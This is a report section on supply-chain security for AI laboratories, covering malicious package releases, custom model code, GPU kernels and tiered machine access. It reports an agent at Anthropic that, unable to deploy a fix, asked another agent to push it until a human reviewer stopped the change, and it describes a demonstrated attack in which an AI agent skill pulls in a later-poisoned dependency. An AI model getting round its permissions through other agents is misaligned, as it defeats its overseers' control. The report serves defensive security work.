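| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
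| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

These figures count each repository once, however much it is used, so DeepSeek-R1, a famous language model and the study's example of custom code, counts the same as an upload nobody has opened. The study also identified most of the repositories by a tag or by file names, so it may include some that would load without custom code. Even so, a researcher who works on new language models probably encounters custom code much more often than 1.74% of the time. About 64% of the custom models on Hugging Face are for text generation, and the number of new repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. No comparable count seems to exist for Git installs or build-time downloads.

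In Transformers, the `revision` argument pins a model to one commit, and `code_revision` does the same for model code kept in a separate repository. The loaded code may download more files, and pinning the outer repository does not pin those. A code checker flagged as unsafe 3,803 places in Hugging Face repositories where load-time code downloaded something from the site without a fixed revision, though many of these downloads may be harmless weights or settings.

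Siddiq and colleagues ran several malware scanners that Hugging Face uses on uploads, and they flagged nothing in the code that runs when a model loads. These tools mainly examine weight files, so a clean result is weak evidence that the Python files beside them are safe.

### Compiled kernels

Hugging Face also distributes kernels, which are small compiled routines for GPUs. The *Transformers documentation* shows that a researcher can get FlashAttention this way by adding one argument when loading a model. This avoids the problem of installing FlashAttention, but the project's list of Python packages then has no record of it.

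A malicious kernel could do as much damage as a malicious package, because it runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it. Hugging Face's *🤗 Kernels* (2026) explains that by default the kernels library loads only kernels from publishers on a trusted list, and that people must apply before they can publish kernels. A researcher who wants a kernel from a publisher not on the list has to set `trust_remote_code=True`.

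A kernel's version number identifies a build less precisely than a PyPI package's does. Asking for version 1 gets the latest build in that series, according to Hugging Face's *Quickstart*, so the same program can load different binaries on different days. An attacker who took over a trusted publisher's account could send a malicious build to everyone who loads the kernel by version number. Publishers can sign their kernels, and users can check a signature with a separate command, but in July 2026 the library did not yet check signatures when loading kernels. Hugging Face's *Kernels API Reference* describes an option to specify a commit instead of a version. This protects against a replaced build, but users have to update the commit by hand.

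### Scripts that declare their own dependencies

A Python script can list the packages it needs in a comment at the top:

```
# /// script
# dependencies = ["kettle-tools"]
# ///
```

When someone starts the script with `uv run`, uv reads the comment, creates a temporary environment, installs the newest versions the list allows and runs the script. This makes an analysis easy to share, because the recipient doesn't have to set anything up.

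In January 2026 the security company SafeDep demonstrated in its *Agent Skills Threat Model* how an attacker could use a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can load for a particular task. The example skill was presented as a code formatter. Its script was a few harmless lines that called one package, and its dependency list didn't specify a version. A reviewer could have read the script and the package and correctly found nothing wrong. The package's owner could then publish a malicious version, which the package manager uv would install and run with the agent's permissions the next time it resolved the dependencies. SafeDep did not run any malicious code.

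Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that no review before installation can catch this attack, because the malicious code doesn't exist at that point. Their evidence is a demonstration by SafeDep, not a real attack. Any unpinned `pip install` has the same weakness, but scripts make it worse because people think of them as finished files they have already checked. uv may reuse an environment it created earlier on the same machine, so newly rented machines are probably the most exposed.

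SafeDep recommends pinning the dependency to a version, but that leaves its transitive dependencies unpinned. `uv lock --script` pins those too, by recording the full set of packages in a lockfile next to the script. The researcher then has to share and update two files instead of one.

An internal mirror that approves individual versions also covers these scripts. However, a script's opening comment can name a different package index, so the mirror is reliable only if the machine can't reach other servers. Li and colleagues describe skills that use no packages and instead have the agent download code from a web address and run it. Whoever controls the address can change that code after the review.

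### Building difficult packages once

For packages like FlashAttention, an organisation can build the wheel centrally and publish it on its internal index. A reviewer picks a commit, and the build service downloads the source and build dependencies, checks them against recorded digests, disconnects from the internet and compiles the wheel. The service gives the wheel its own version label, such as `2.8.3+lab1`, to distinguish it from other builds. Researchers then install it like any other package, checking its digest, and don't have to run build code.

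A central build service has to disable the step that downloads a prebuilt binary from GitHub, or it may only republish that binary. FlashAttention has a setting for this, `FLASH_ATTENTION_FORCE_BUILD`. Central building does not protect against malicious source code, because the service will compile that too.

The machine time needed to build wheels depends on how many combinations of CUDA, PyTorch and Python versions the researchers use. Mila's example job for building FlashAttention for one combination reserves four processor cores and 128 GB of memory for up to three hours. A laboratory with two CUDA versions, three PyTorch versions and three Python versions needs 18 wheels, which would take at most 54 hours to build one after another. Each new PyTorch release adds six wheels. Supporting nightly builds would add six every day, so most services would probably leave those to the researchers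 who need them.

Some newer packages need far fewer builds. PyTorch's FlashAttention 3 wheels use a stable interface, so each one works with Python 3.10 or later and PyTorch 2.9 or later. The same laboratory would need two of those wheels instead of 18 if all its machines had the same operating system and processor type.

A small group can copy wheels from someone else's build service instead of compiling its own. Astral's GPU indexes, for example, include DeepSpeed, mamba-ssm and detectron2, which are all awkward to compile. The group then has to trust Astral's builds, and a researcher who needs a combination of versions that Astral hasn't built still has to wait for somebody to compile it.

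### Turning off remote code

Transformers does not run a model's Python files unless the researcher sets `trust_remote_code=True`. This protection is easy to defeat because many published examples include the setting and people copy them. Older versions of Transformers also had flaws in the protection. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) describes one, fixed in version 5.3.0, that let a model run remote code even without the setting. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* describes another, fixed in version 5.5.0.

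A laboratory can strengthen the default restriction on remote code by having researchers load models only from an internal store. A reviewer reads the Python files in each new model's repository and copies the approved commit to the store, and the laboratory allows remote code only from there. The reading should be manageable, since Siddiq and colleagues found 67,009 files that could run on loading in about 46,000 repositories, or about 1.5 per repository. Many repositories are variants of the same model and presumably contain identical code, which a reviewer could recognise by its hash.

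Waiting for the review will still annoy researchers, since models with custom code are often the newest ones, which they want to try on the day of release. An isolated machine without credentials would let them do so before the review.

### Blocking outbound traffic

A firewall can cover all of these routes, as well as any nobody has thought of. If a build machine can reach only the internal index, the internal Git copies and the model store, FlashAttention's build step can't download a wheel from outside, and a script can't install packages from an outside index it specifies. The same rule has to apply to the machines that load models and run scripts, because much of this code arrives after the build. The firewall limits where code can come from, but code that gets in may still misuse whatever the machine can reach.

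Code blocked from one site may still arrive through another. *flash-attn prebuilt wheels (Linux x86_64)* is a collection of FlashAttention wheels that someone copied to Hugging Face because some build environments could reach it but could not reliably reach GitHub's release files. It lists a SHA-256 digest for each file, and users can compare a wheel with the official one on another machine. But anyone can upload files to Hugging Face, so a firewall that allows the whole site for its models also allows binaries from strangers.

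The main drawback for researchers is that unfamiliar projects fail the first time. The build stops with a network error, and the researcher has to work out what it was trying to download and ask for an internal copy. Some academic clusters already have similar limits. Mila tells users to add `--offline` to `uv run` on clusters whose compute nodes have no internet access, which works if they have already installed everything.

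## Workarounds, exemptions and unfinished rollouts

By May 2026 OpenAI had chosen a waiting period as one of its defences against malicious packages. Malware still infected two employees' machines that month because those machines did not yet have the new setting. Controls also fail when staff work around them or when administrators grant exceptions that nobody revokes.

### Axios in a signing workflow

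On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's account and published two malicious releases of Axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million downloads a week. *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) found that version 1.14.1 had the same source code as 1.14.0 plus one new dependency, which installed a remote-control program on the user's machine. The attack lasted from 00:21 to 03:25 UTC, when npm removed the packages. Google linked the attack to a North Korean group, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), published by the news site Axios, which is unrelated to the library.

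An automated job at OpenAI downloaded and ran version 1.14.1 of Axios that day. The job helped to sign the company's Mac applications, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on 10 April. It had access to the signing certificate, which lets a Mac confirm that an application comes from OpenAI, and to the material for notarisation, Apple's check on Mac software. A thief could have used them to pass off malware as ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI or Atlas. OpenAI replaced the certificate, although it concluded that the malware had probably not taken it, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job loaded the certificate.

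OpenAI blamed two faults in the job's configuration. The job identified a GitHub action (a reusable automated step) by a floating tag, which can be moved to different code, instead of by a commit hash. It also set no minimum age for new packages, which was probably the more serious fault. A commit hash pins the action's own code, but not necessarily the packages the action installs when it runs, and OpenAI does not explain how the action came to install Axios. A half-day waiting period would have excluded Axios 1.14.1 regardless of how it was requested.

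A provenance check could also have caught the release. npm's records showed that Axios's maintainers had published 1.14.0 through an automated workflow. The attacker published 1.14.1 directly from the maintainer's account, so it had no such record. Axios had set up this safer publishing method for its 1.x releases but had not finished the rollout, and its 0.x releases still relied on a long-lived token.

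OpenAI said it found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. Passwords, API keys and OpenAI's applications for other platforms were unaffected.

### TanStack's 84 malicious releases

Six weeks later, an attacker took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. One of the affected packages has more than 12.7 million downloads a week. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) describes how the attacker used the project's own release system, so they did not need an npm password.

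On 11 May the attacker proposed a code change on GitHub. One of TanStack's automated workflows built the proposed code to measure its size. The workflow's author had recognised that such code was untrusted and had intended the job to have read-only permissions, but those permissions did not cover the cache, a store of downloaded packages that the project's workflows share. The attacker's code put malicious files in the cache under the name that the release workflow would later look for. The attacker then removed the malicious code from the proposal and closed the proposal, but the files stayed in the cache.

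Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the malicious files, which read a short-lived publishing token from the machine's memory. The project's tests failed, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, but the malware used the token to publish directly to npm. A second run did the same, and by 19:26 UTC each of the 42 packages had two malicious versions.

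TanStack had no internal alert for unexpected releases. It says outside researchers found the attack within about 20 minutes, although its own timeline puts the first report at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload. At about 21:00 its developers began marking the affected versions as deprecated, which warns users but still lets them install. npm's rules stopped the developers from withdrawing most of the packages, so the files stayed available until npm removed them. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), developers discussing the attack noted that many organisations don't know their workflows share a cache.

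The malicious releases had valid provenance attestations because TanStack's real release workflow had produced the token. VentureBeat (2026) reported that every release had an attestation at Build Level 3 of SLSA, the framework for software producers. SLSA (2026) disputes the level because Level 3 requires builds to be isolated from one another and signing credentials to be out of reach of the build's own steps, and the attack exploited the lack of both. The signatures were still genuine, and the repository and workflow were the expected ones, so a laboratory that automatically admitted updates on those grounds would have admitted the malware. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that in August attackers published ten malicious versions of another JavaScript package, again all with valid provenance.

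The TanStack malware also spread by republishing other packages that its victims maintained. VentureBeat cites a count of 172 packages across npm and PyPI within 48 hours. One was the Python library of Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) says that an affected developer device was involved and that the company's infrastructure was not. The malicious Python release, 2.4.6, was on PyPI for about three hours and stole credentials from Linux machines that imported it. The security vendor GajShield reports that Mistral also confirmed that a system for managing its code was compromised, which would make the incident more serious than the advisory suggests.

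### The two machines at OpenAI

Two employee devices at OpenAI were among those infected. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026), OpenAI says that after the Axios incident it sped up work on stricter protection for the credentials in its build systems, a minimum release age in its package managers, and software to check the provenance of new packages. It was introducing these controls in phases, and the two devices had not yet received the configuration that would have blocked the malicious package.

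The waiting period was the control that mattered here, since the compromised package would have passed a check for a valid attestation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* (2026), OpenAI has not said which TanStack package the employees installed. OpenAI also did not say what share of its machines already had the setting, so outsiders can't tell how far the rollout had progressed.

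The attacker used the two devices to reach some of the internal code repositories that the employees could access, and took what OpenAI calls limited credential material. Those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products, and OpenAI says the incident affected its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. The company found no evidence that the attacker had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, changed OpenAI's software, or used the stolen credentials. Neither statement mentions model weights, though "intellectual property" presumably includes them.

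Companies have good reason to introduce a setting in phases, because a mistake could stop every build at once. But the risk during the rollout depends on how often attacks occur. LiteLLM, Axios, Lightning and TanStack all had malicious releases in the seven weeks between 24 March and 11 May 2026. At that rate, a rollout lasting a month or two will probably overlap with at least one attack.

If a laboratory rolls out a minimum package age evenly across its machines over 60 days, the average machine waits 30 days for it. Starting with the machines that can reach signing keys or model weights would shorten the wait where an infection would do the most harm. Enforcing the minimum age on an internal mirror would be quicker, provided machines can't bypass the mirror.

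### What the clean-up cost

OpenAI did not say how much it spent on replacing its certificates. The work in April included hiring a forensics firm, publishing new builds of every Mac application, asking Apple to block new notarisations under the old certificate, and checking that all earlier notarisations were genuine. Mac users had until 8 May to update before older versions lost support. The replacement certificate lasted only about a month. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI had to re-sign its applications for all four platforms, and Mac users had to update again by 12 June.

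Both deadlines were a compromise. Revoking a certificate at once might have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of genuine applications, but by waiting, OpenAI left a possibly stolen certificate partly usable for about a month, with Apple's notarisation block as the main protection.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, gave a more detailed account of how the attack affected it in *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). Its build machines ran the TanStack malware at 19:21 UTC, about a minute after the first malicious upload. The company replaced the exposed credentials but missed one, which an attacker used to copy all its repositories. The attacker demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay.

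Grafana Labs then froze all non-critical code changes for eight days. Its engineers did 1,500 security reviews of code changes and another 2,300 in one critical repository, scanned 1,200 repositories, and audited 280 applications connected to its GitHub account. If the two sets of reviews don't overlap and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews alone would have taken one person about 1,270 hours, or 32 working weeks. An audit by the security company Mandiant found no sign of tampering in the code that users receive.

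### Why staff work around controls

OpenAI's two employees had apparently done nothing wrong, but other failures begin when someone knows a rule and decides not to follow it. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about such decisions. People weighed the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for themselves against those they saw for the organisation. They complied up to a point, which the researchers compare to the limit of a financial budget. An organisation can use this limited willingness to comply for the rules that matter most, or waste it.

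If this is right, other demands on researchers' patience make them less willing to put up with package controls. People might avoid an approval queue that takes only a day because they have already lost an hour that week to passwords and access requests. The idea is plausible, but a laboratory can't work out from 17 interviews how much delay its staff will accept.

In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed interviews of about 50 minutes each with 118 employees of a multinational company in the United States and Britain.

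| What interviewees reported | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Taking active steps to protect information | 108 |
| Security measures blocking their main task | 53 |
| Security rules slowing their work | 47 |
| Using unofficial methods when blocked | 43 |
| Finding their own solutions because IT support was slow | 38 |
| Employees using colleagues' accounts to get access | 13 |

Most of these people cared about security. When the official method didn't work for them, they often devised another that they believed was safe enough, which Kirlappos and colleagues call "shadow security". One person moved files on an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted the copy, which they admitted wasn't perfect but found quicker and easier than following the policy. Another described a new colleague who used other people's logins for about four months while waiting for access to the team's systems, and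 who was about to leave by the time it arrived.

The counts are rough. Participants volunteered through a company newsletter, so they may have had stronger views than their colleagues. The interviewers did not press anyone to admit breaking rules, so the true numbers may be higher. A separate interview study of 126 employees, *Comply or die is dead*, also traced non-compliance to a conflict between security and productive work.

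None of these three studies looked at package installation or machine learning researchers. Researchers may be more likely to find workarounds, because they have the technical skill and change their tools often, but they may also understand the danger of malicious code better than the average office worker.

In interviews, nineteen employees told Kirlappos and colleagues that they behaved securely because it took little effort or came with something they already did. An internal mirror already configured on every new machine works the same way, since the researcher types the usual command and never has to think about the policy.

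### Friction at AI laboratories

Anthropic provides the most direct account of a package queue at an AI laboratory. In an undated customer story by Socket, which sells package scanning, the engineer Ziyad Edher recalls reviewing 5 to 10 dependencies a day at 15 minutes each, a total of 75 to 150 minutes. Edher said this "quickly became unsustainable" as the company grew, and that updates to existing packages added to the load. The manual reviews also delayed researchers who wanted new tools.

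Five to ten a day is 25 to 50 a week, less than a tenth of the 540 items in the earlier queue calculation. The company was smaller then, and the account doesn't say whether the figure included transitive dependencies. Even so, a queue can become a burden at far fewer than hundreds of items a week.

Anthropic now sends each package request to Socket's scanner, approves packages that score above a threshold and has people review the rest. Socket says this removed 95% of the manual reviews and saved security engineers more than five hours a week. These figures come from Socket's own advertisement, which includes no rate for missed malware and no report of any researcher bypassing the old review queue.

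Outside AI companies, trusted research environments are the most open about restricting packages, and their operators complained mainly about duplicated reviews. In banks and government laboratories, staff who face deadlines and a slow review queue probably behave much like the employees Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed, but this is an inference.

### Kinds of workaround

| Workaround | Documented example | Where | What the organisation loses |
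|---|---|---|---|
| A second machine | An employee carried a locked laptop and an unlocked one for installing software | Multinational company | Control over what the second machine installs |
| Local copies | Twelve employees kept copies of active files because of connection problems | Multinational company | A single, current version |
| Borrowed access | Employees used colleagues' accounts while waiting for their own | Multinational company | A reliable record of who did what |
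| Borrowed access by an AI agent | An agent that could not deploy code asked another agent to do it | Anthropic | Separation between the two agents' permissions |
| A blanket exemption | A switch turned off hash checking for automated jobs | Mozilla | Any check on the exempt jobs |

The company owned the unlocked laptop, so somebody had presumably approved it. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that a person who tires of carrying two computers may do everything on the one with fewer restrictions. A researcher with a locked laptop for sensitive work and an open one for experiments would be tempted to do the same.

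Pasting source code into a project is the package equivalent of keeping a local copy. This can be reasonable for a short function that someone has read. If someone pastes in a whole library, though, the lockfile doesn't list it, so a vulnerability scanner may miss it and the project doesn't receive its fixes.

Researchers can also borrow a colleague's environment instead of an account, for example by running a container image that already has the package they need. The image may be months old or built for a project with looser rules. If the package turns out to be malicious, the mirror's log will record the colleague's download but not the machines that later ran the image.

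AI agents can also find workarounds. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent that investigated faults and could write a fix but not deploy it. After a model upgrade, it messaged another agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human reviewer stopped the change. Clinton concluded that limits on an agent must account for the other agents it can contact. Similarly, restricting an agent to approved packages offers little protection if it can ask an unrestricted agent to install others.

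Apart from this case, the table's examples come from outside AI laboratories. OpenAI's two incidents involved missing settings rather than staff avoiding them. Clinton reports that Anthropic steers non-technical teams towards an official platform for hosting their applications, to prevent what security staff call shadow IT. This suggests that unofficial systems are a concern there, but it isn't evidence of how often researchers bypass package controls.

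### How exemptions accumulate

A deadline is a common reason for a first exemption. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule so that it could publish more often, and an attacker hijacked its release process the same week. A research group might turn off its waiting period the night before a conference deadline, and no one is responsible for turning it back on the next morning unless the group assigned someone in advance.

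Seniority makes some requests hard to refuse. A reviewer who rejects a new researcher's package may approve the same package for the head of a project. The exemption can spread when the rest of the team copies the senior person's working configuration. In the company Kirlappos and colleagues studied, 29 employees said their managers controlled access to data, yet the three managers interviewed had received no security training. Managers also answer for their team's output, so they have a reason to approve requests.

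Administrators sometimes exempt a whole index because one package fails. For example, when a waiting period blocks PyTorch's builds, exempting the entire index takes one line. An exemption for only torch and its matching Triton build takes longer to write and has to be updated when PyTorch adds a dependency. However, the index-wide exemption also covers hundreds of files that don't need one.

The most persistent problem is the lack of an end date. Mozilla's switch was still there eight years after a developer asked for its removal. Old access rights also persist. An attacker used a GitHub token linked to the TanStack attack to copy about 170 private repositories from the security company CrowdSec through a former employee's account, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub Repositories* (2026). Nineteen of the employees interviewed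 by Kirlappos and colleagues had worried about poor access management in their own company, such as former staff who still knew a password.

The effect of an end date is easy to calculate. In the long run, the average number of open exemptions is

exemptions granted per month × average life in months.

Suppose a laboratory grants four exemptions a month. If none expires, it has 48 after a year and 144 after three. If each lasts 30 days and holders renew a quarter of them at each expiry, the average exemption lasts 30 / (1 − 0.25) = 40 days, and only about five are open at a time. One person can review five exemptions in a short meeting, but nobody is likely to reread 144.

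An exemption has to end automatically to work. A reminder to the person who requested it is weaker, because that person benefits from leaving it in place. The record should name the package, the machines concerned, the reason, and someone responsible for the exemption. An exemption for a single release, which Cargo allows, needs no end date.

### Measuring whether a control still works

Clinton describes a dashboard at Anthropic that combines the main measures from every security process, and says the company samples its automated approvals so that people can check them. Clinton warns that the whole arrangement degrades if its instructions go stale or nobody checks the agents' decisions. The article doesn't list the measures or give results. For package controls, these would be a reasonable start:

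| Measure | Sign of decay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of machines enforcing the policy | The share falls, or stops rising during a rollout | Rented machines may be missing from the total |
| Downloads that bypass the mirror | Machines connect directly to public indexes | Personal machines do not appear in the logs |
| Age of open exemptions | The median or the oldest keeps rising | A renewal may reset the date |
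| Approval time | The median or the slowest tenth gets longer | People may stop sending requests |

The reported share of machines with the waiting period can be wrong if the list of machines is incomplete. Suppose a laboratory lists 1,000 laptops, and 970 of them, or 97%, have the waiting period. If the list omits 400 rented GPU machines started that week, and only 200 of those have the setting, the real share is 1,170 out of 1,400, or 84%.

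Testing the control is also better than reading the configuration file, since a misspelled setting can look correct and do nothing. The laboratory can upload a harmless new package to an index that supplies upload times, then try to install it on each type of machine. If the installation succeeds, that machine is not enforcing the wait. Testing new container images as well would catch machines that exist for only a few hours.

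A median approval time can hide the long delays that lead people to bypass the queue. If 54 of 60 weekly requests take two hours and the other six take three weeks, the median is two hours, yet 18 requests are stuck at any moment. These are probably for the obscure packages that most need a reviewer. Reporting the slowest tenth separately would help reviewers notice these requests and either decide on them or offer the researcher an isolated machine.

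A target for approval time gives reviewers an incentive to approve everything, because that is the quickest way to meet it. A second person can detect this by rechecking a random sample of approvals.

Researchers may be dissatisfied even when complaints are few and the request queue is short. Eight employees in the study by Kirlappos and colleagues said their security concerns had gone unnoticed, and people who expect no response may stop reporting problems. If researchers keep starting new projects while their package requests fall by half, someone should ask them where they are getting their packages and make clear that an honest answer won't get anyone into trouble.

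## Separating exploratory work from sensitive systems

If the same package rules cover every machine, a researcher trying a library on public data waits as long as one working with an unreleased model. The delay encourages workarounds and protects very little. A laboratory can instead set each machine's rules according to what it can access. A machine with no access to anything sensitive can install almost any package, while one that can read frontier weights runs only code that the laboratory has reviewed.

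### Three levels

Suppose a laboratory divides its machines into three levels: open, shared and sensitive.

| | Open | Shared | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical machine | Rented GPU machine, deleted within days | Research cluster | Server with frontier weights, or a signing system |
| What it can reach | Public data and models | Internal datasets and code | Weights or signing keys |
| Packages | Anything, from any index | Locked versions from the internal mirror | Packages the laboratory has reviewed and built |
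| Credentials | None that outlast the machine | Short-lived, for one project | Kept off the machine where possible |
| Outbound traffic | The internet, but no internal systems | Internal servers only | A few reviewed connections with a limit on output |

Keeping credentials off the open machines takes some care. Cloud providers often give a new machine a role, and any program on the machine can then request temporary credentials for that role. SSH agent forwarding lets programs on the remote machine use the keys on a researcher's laptop while the connection lasts. Downloading a restricted model may leave an access token on the disk.

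The researcher's laptop doesn't belong at the open level, because it holds email and saved passwords and can reach internal code. Experimental packages have to go on the remote machine, even when installing them on the laptop would be quicker.

### Saucer at each level

Under this arrangement, the researcher can try saucer, the little-known library released with a paper, without anyone's approval. On Monday the researcher rents an open machine, installs saucer and its eight unfamiliar dependencies, and tests it on a small public model. uv writes a lockfile with the versions and digests of all nine packages. If saucer turns out to be useless, the researcher deletes the machine, and no reviewer has spent time on it.

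On Wednesday the researcher wants to run saucer on an internal dataset, so they have to promote the experiment to the shared cluster. They submit the experiment's source code and lockfile, text files that a reviewer can read. They can't bring a container image, installed packages or saved Python objects, because malware on the open machine could have altered any of these.

Malware could have altered the lockfile too, so a checking service downloads its own copies of the nine packages from PyPI and compares their digests with the recorded ones. If they match, it checks each release's age, scans the files and confirms that a wheel exists. A reviewer looks at anything the service flags, and at saucer even if it isn't flagged, because so few people use it. The service then copies the approved files to the mirror and changes only the download addresses in the lockfile, not the versions or digests,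 so the cluster installs exactly the files that the researcher tested. Either the package reviewer or the dataset's owner can stop this promotion.

Two weeks later the researcher wants to use saucer to study how an unreleased model works internally. At this level the reviewer asks whether the laboratory needs the library at all. The experiment uses two functions, about 150 lines in total, which depend only on PyTorch. The researcher copies them into the laboratory's own repository, with their licence, and two people approve the change, so none of the nine packages has access to the weights. If the experiment had needed the whole library, someone would have had to read the source code of all nine packages, and the build service would have compiled and signed them without an internet connection.

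The lockfile can't move to the sensitive level unchanged, because packages built internally have different digests. The new lockfile should name the one it replaces, and the researcher should run a small test on a public model at both levels to check that the results agree. The team responsible for the weights can veto the move, and the head of the research project shouldn't be able to overrule that team.

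Nightly builds can follow the same route. A researcher can install last night's PyTorch on an open machine without a waiting period. The shared cluster uses nightlies that the laboratory has scanned and copied. The sensitive level would normally use a stable release that the laboratory has built.

### The case for limiting access

The main argument for this design is that a malicious package will eventually run, whatever the laboratory does to keep it out. The approval queue in the earlier example handled 540 items a week, or about 28,000 a year. If 1 in 10,000 is malicious and the scanner misses one in six of those, a malicious package gets through about once every two years, and the chance of at least one getting through in five years is about 90%. These rates are assumptions, and the queue should shrink as the index fills, but a large laboratory would be unwise to assume it will never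 run malware.

Limits on access also work however the code arrived, whereas a waiting period or an allowlist covers only some routes.

### The case for gating packages everywhere

Some research needs more than public data and a small model from the start. A library that speeds up training across a thousand GPUs is hard to judge on one. A tool for studying a model's internal workings may behave differently on a small model than on the one the researcher cares about. If the open level can't support this work, researchers will stop using it.

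The greater danger is that managers make the open level useful by allowing one internal dataset on it, then a storage key, then a copy of a partly trained model. The laboratory then has sensitive machines that can install anything, while everyone still thinks of them as harmless.

Even a machine without weights or credentials may contain something valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the US policy research organisation RAND, deals with the theft of techniques and design knowledge. RAND points out that these are far harder to contain than weights because they exist in source code, experimental systems and people's heads. A researcher who tests an unpublished training method on an open machine exposes the method to every package installed there.

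Whether to separate exploratory work from sensitive systems depends largely on how much of that work can use public models, public data and code that isn't secret. A laboratory can find out by listing the new packages from one month and checking what each experiment needed. Separation is worthwhile if nine in ten of the experiments could have run on an open machine, but if only two in ten could, the money is better spent on a faster approval queue.

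The two approaches also combine well. Open machines can have a three-day waiting period by default, which researchers can override for a nightly build.

### What the malware collected

Reported attacks show some of what malware would find on an open machine. The best documented is the compromised LiteLLM release of October 2026. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found two malicious components that ran every time Python started. Cornelißen lists many things the first one took, including saved browser passwords and tokens for AI coding tools. On cloud machines, it also requested the credentials of the machine's role.

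| Attack | What the malware or attacker took | What an open machine could still lose |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Environment variables, SSH keys, Git settings, files in the home directory | The experiment's own files |
| TanStack malware at OpenAI, May 2026 | Credentials from internal code repositories | Nothing of this kind, as it can't reach the repositories |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | SSH keys, cloud, Kubernetes and Docker credentials, build secrets, browser passwords, AI provider keys | Credentials for the machine's role, if it has one |
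| agent-framework, November 2026 | Cloud credentials, Hugging Face tokens, secrets from other running processes | Any temporary token in use at the time |

These attackers mostly wanted credentials, which favours limiting access, for example by keeping SSH keys off machines used for exploratory work. The lists don't include model weights, but this is weak evidence that weights are safe, because the malware was written to run on anyone's computer and an attacker who gets cloud credentials can look for weights later.

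Short-lived credentials offer only partial protection. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads of the malicious release. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use. A one-hour credential stolen at the start would probably have expired by then. But malware that runs every time Python starts can also steal its replacement, so the laboratory also needs to delete open machines quickly.

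Many organisations use LiteLLM as a gateway that holds their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. Researchers send their requests to the gateway, so the keys don't have to be on every machine. The October malware took those keys from the gateway's database. A laboratory that uses a gateway to keep keys off its open machines therefore has to treat the gateway as a sensitive system and run it on reviewed, internally built packages.

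Gating would also have worked in most of these cases, and it covers laptops, which separating the levels doesn't protect. The infected devices at OpenAI were staff machines with legitimate access to internal repositories. Such machines need both package controls and tighter limits on what they can access.

### RAND's security levels

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting model weights from theft. Each level includes the requirements of those below it.

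| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Main requirement for third-party code |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Check the security reputation of important software before adopting it |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Review the security of suppliers |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keep an inventory of all software, and use as little outside code as possible near the weights |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Run only allowlisted applications, and require SLSA Level 3 for all software |
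| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use only software built internally or supplied by an extremely reliable source |

Ordinary machine learning research becomes difficult at SL3. RAND would let researchers work with weights by calling functions that the security team has reviewed, running arbitrary code in an environment that limits output, or using an isolated network. It acknowledges that many existing workflows fit none of these options, including those that use popular software for debugging and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). RAND also wants any code that accesses the weights to use as little outside code as possible, all of it well established. This requirement is hard to reconcile with permission to run arbitrary code, and saucer would not meet it.

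RAND expects that popular machine learning platforms would fail a strict review at SL4 because they have so many dependencies. The laboratory would have to put great effort into securing them or build its own. SLSA Level 3 covers how a package was built but not its dependencies, so the laboratory has to verify the whole dependency tree separately. An application allowlist that approves the Python interpreter as one application still lets Python import any package, so the laboratory also needs a package allowlist.

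Under RAND's SL3, staff have two days to install critical security updates on their devices. A laboratory with a three-day or seven-day waiting period can meet that deadline only if it exempts security fixes from the wait.

### What an output limit protects

Output limits make large model weights slow to steal. In one of RAND's examples, a server can send out only 400 KB an hour, so extracting 1 TB of weights would take about 285 years. RAND advises assuming that an attacker needs no more than a tenth of the data, because compressed or partial weights may be enough, but even a tenth would take more than 28 years.

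A 3 KB private key would take 27 seconds to send out, so the limit barely protects signing keys or the other credentials that malware has collected in practice. A signing key is safer in a hardware device that signs files without releasing the key. Someone also has to approve each signature, or malware could use the device to sign a malicious file.

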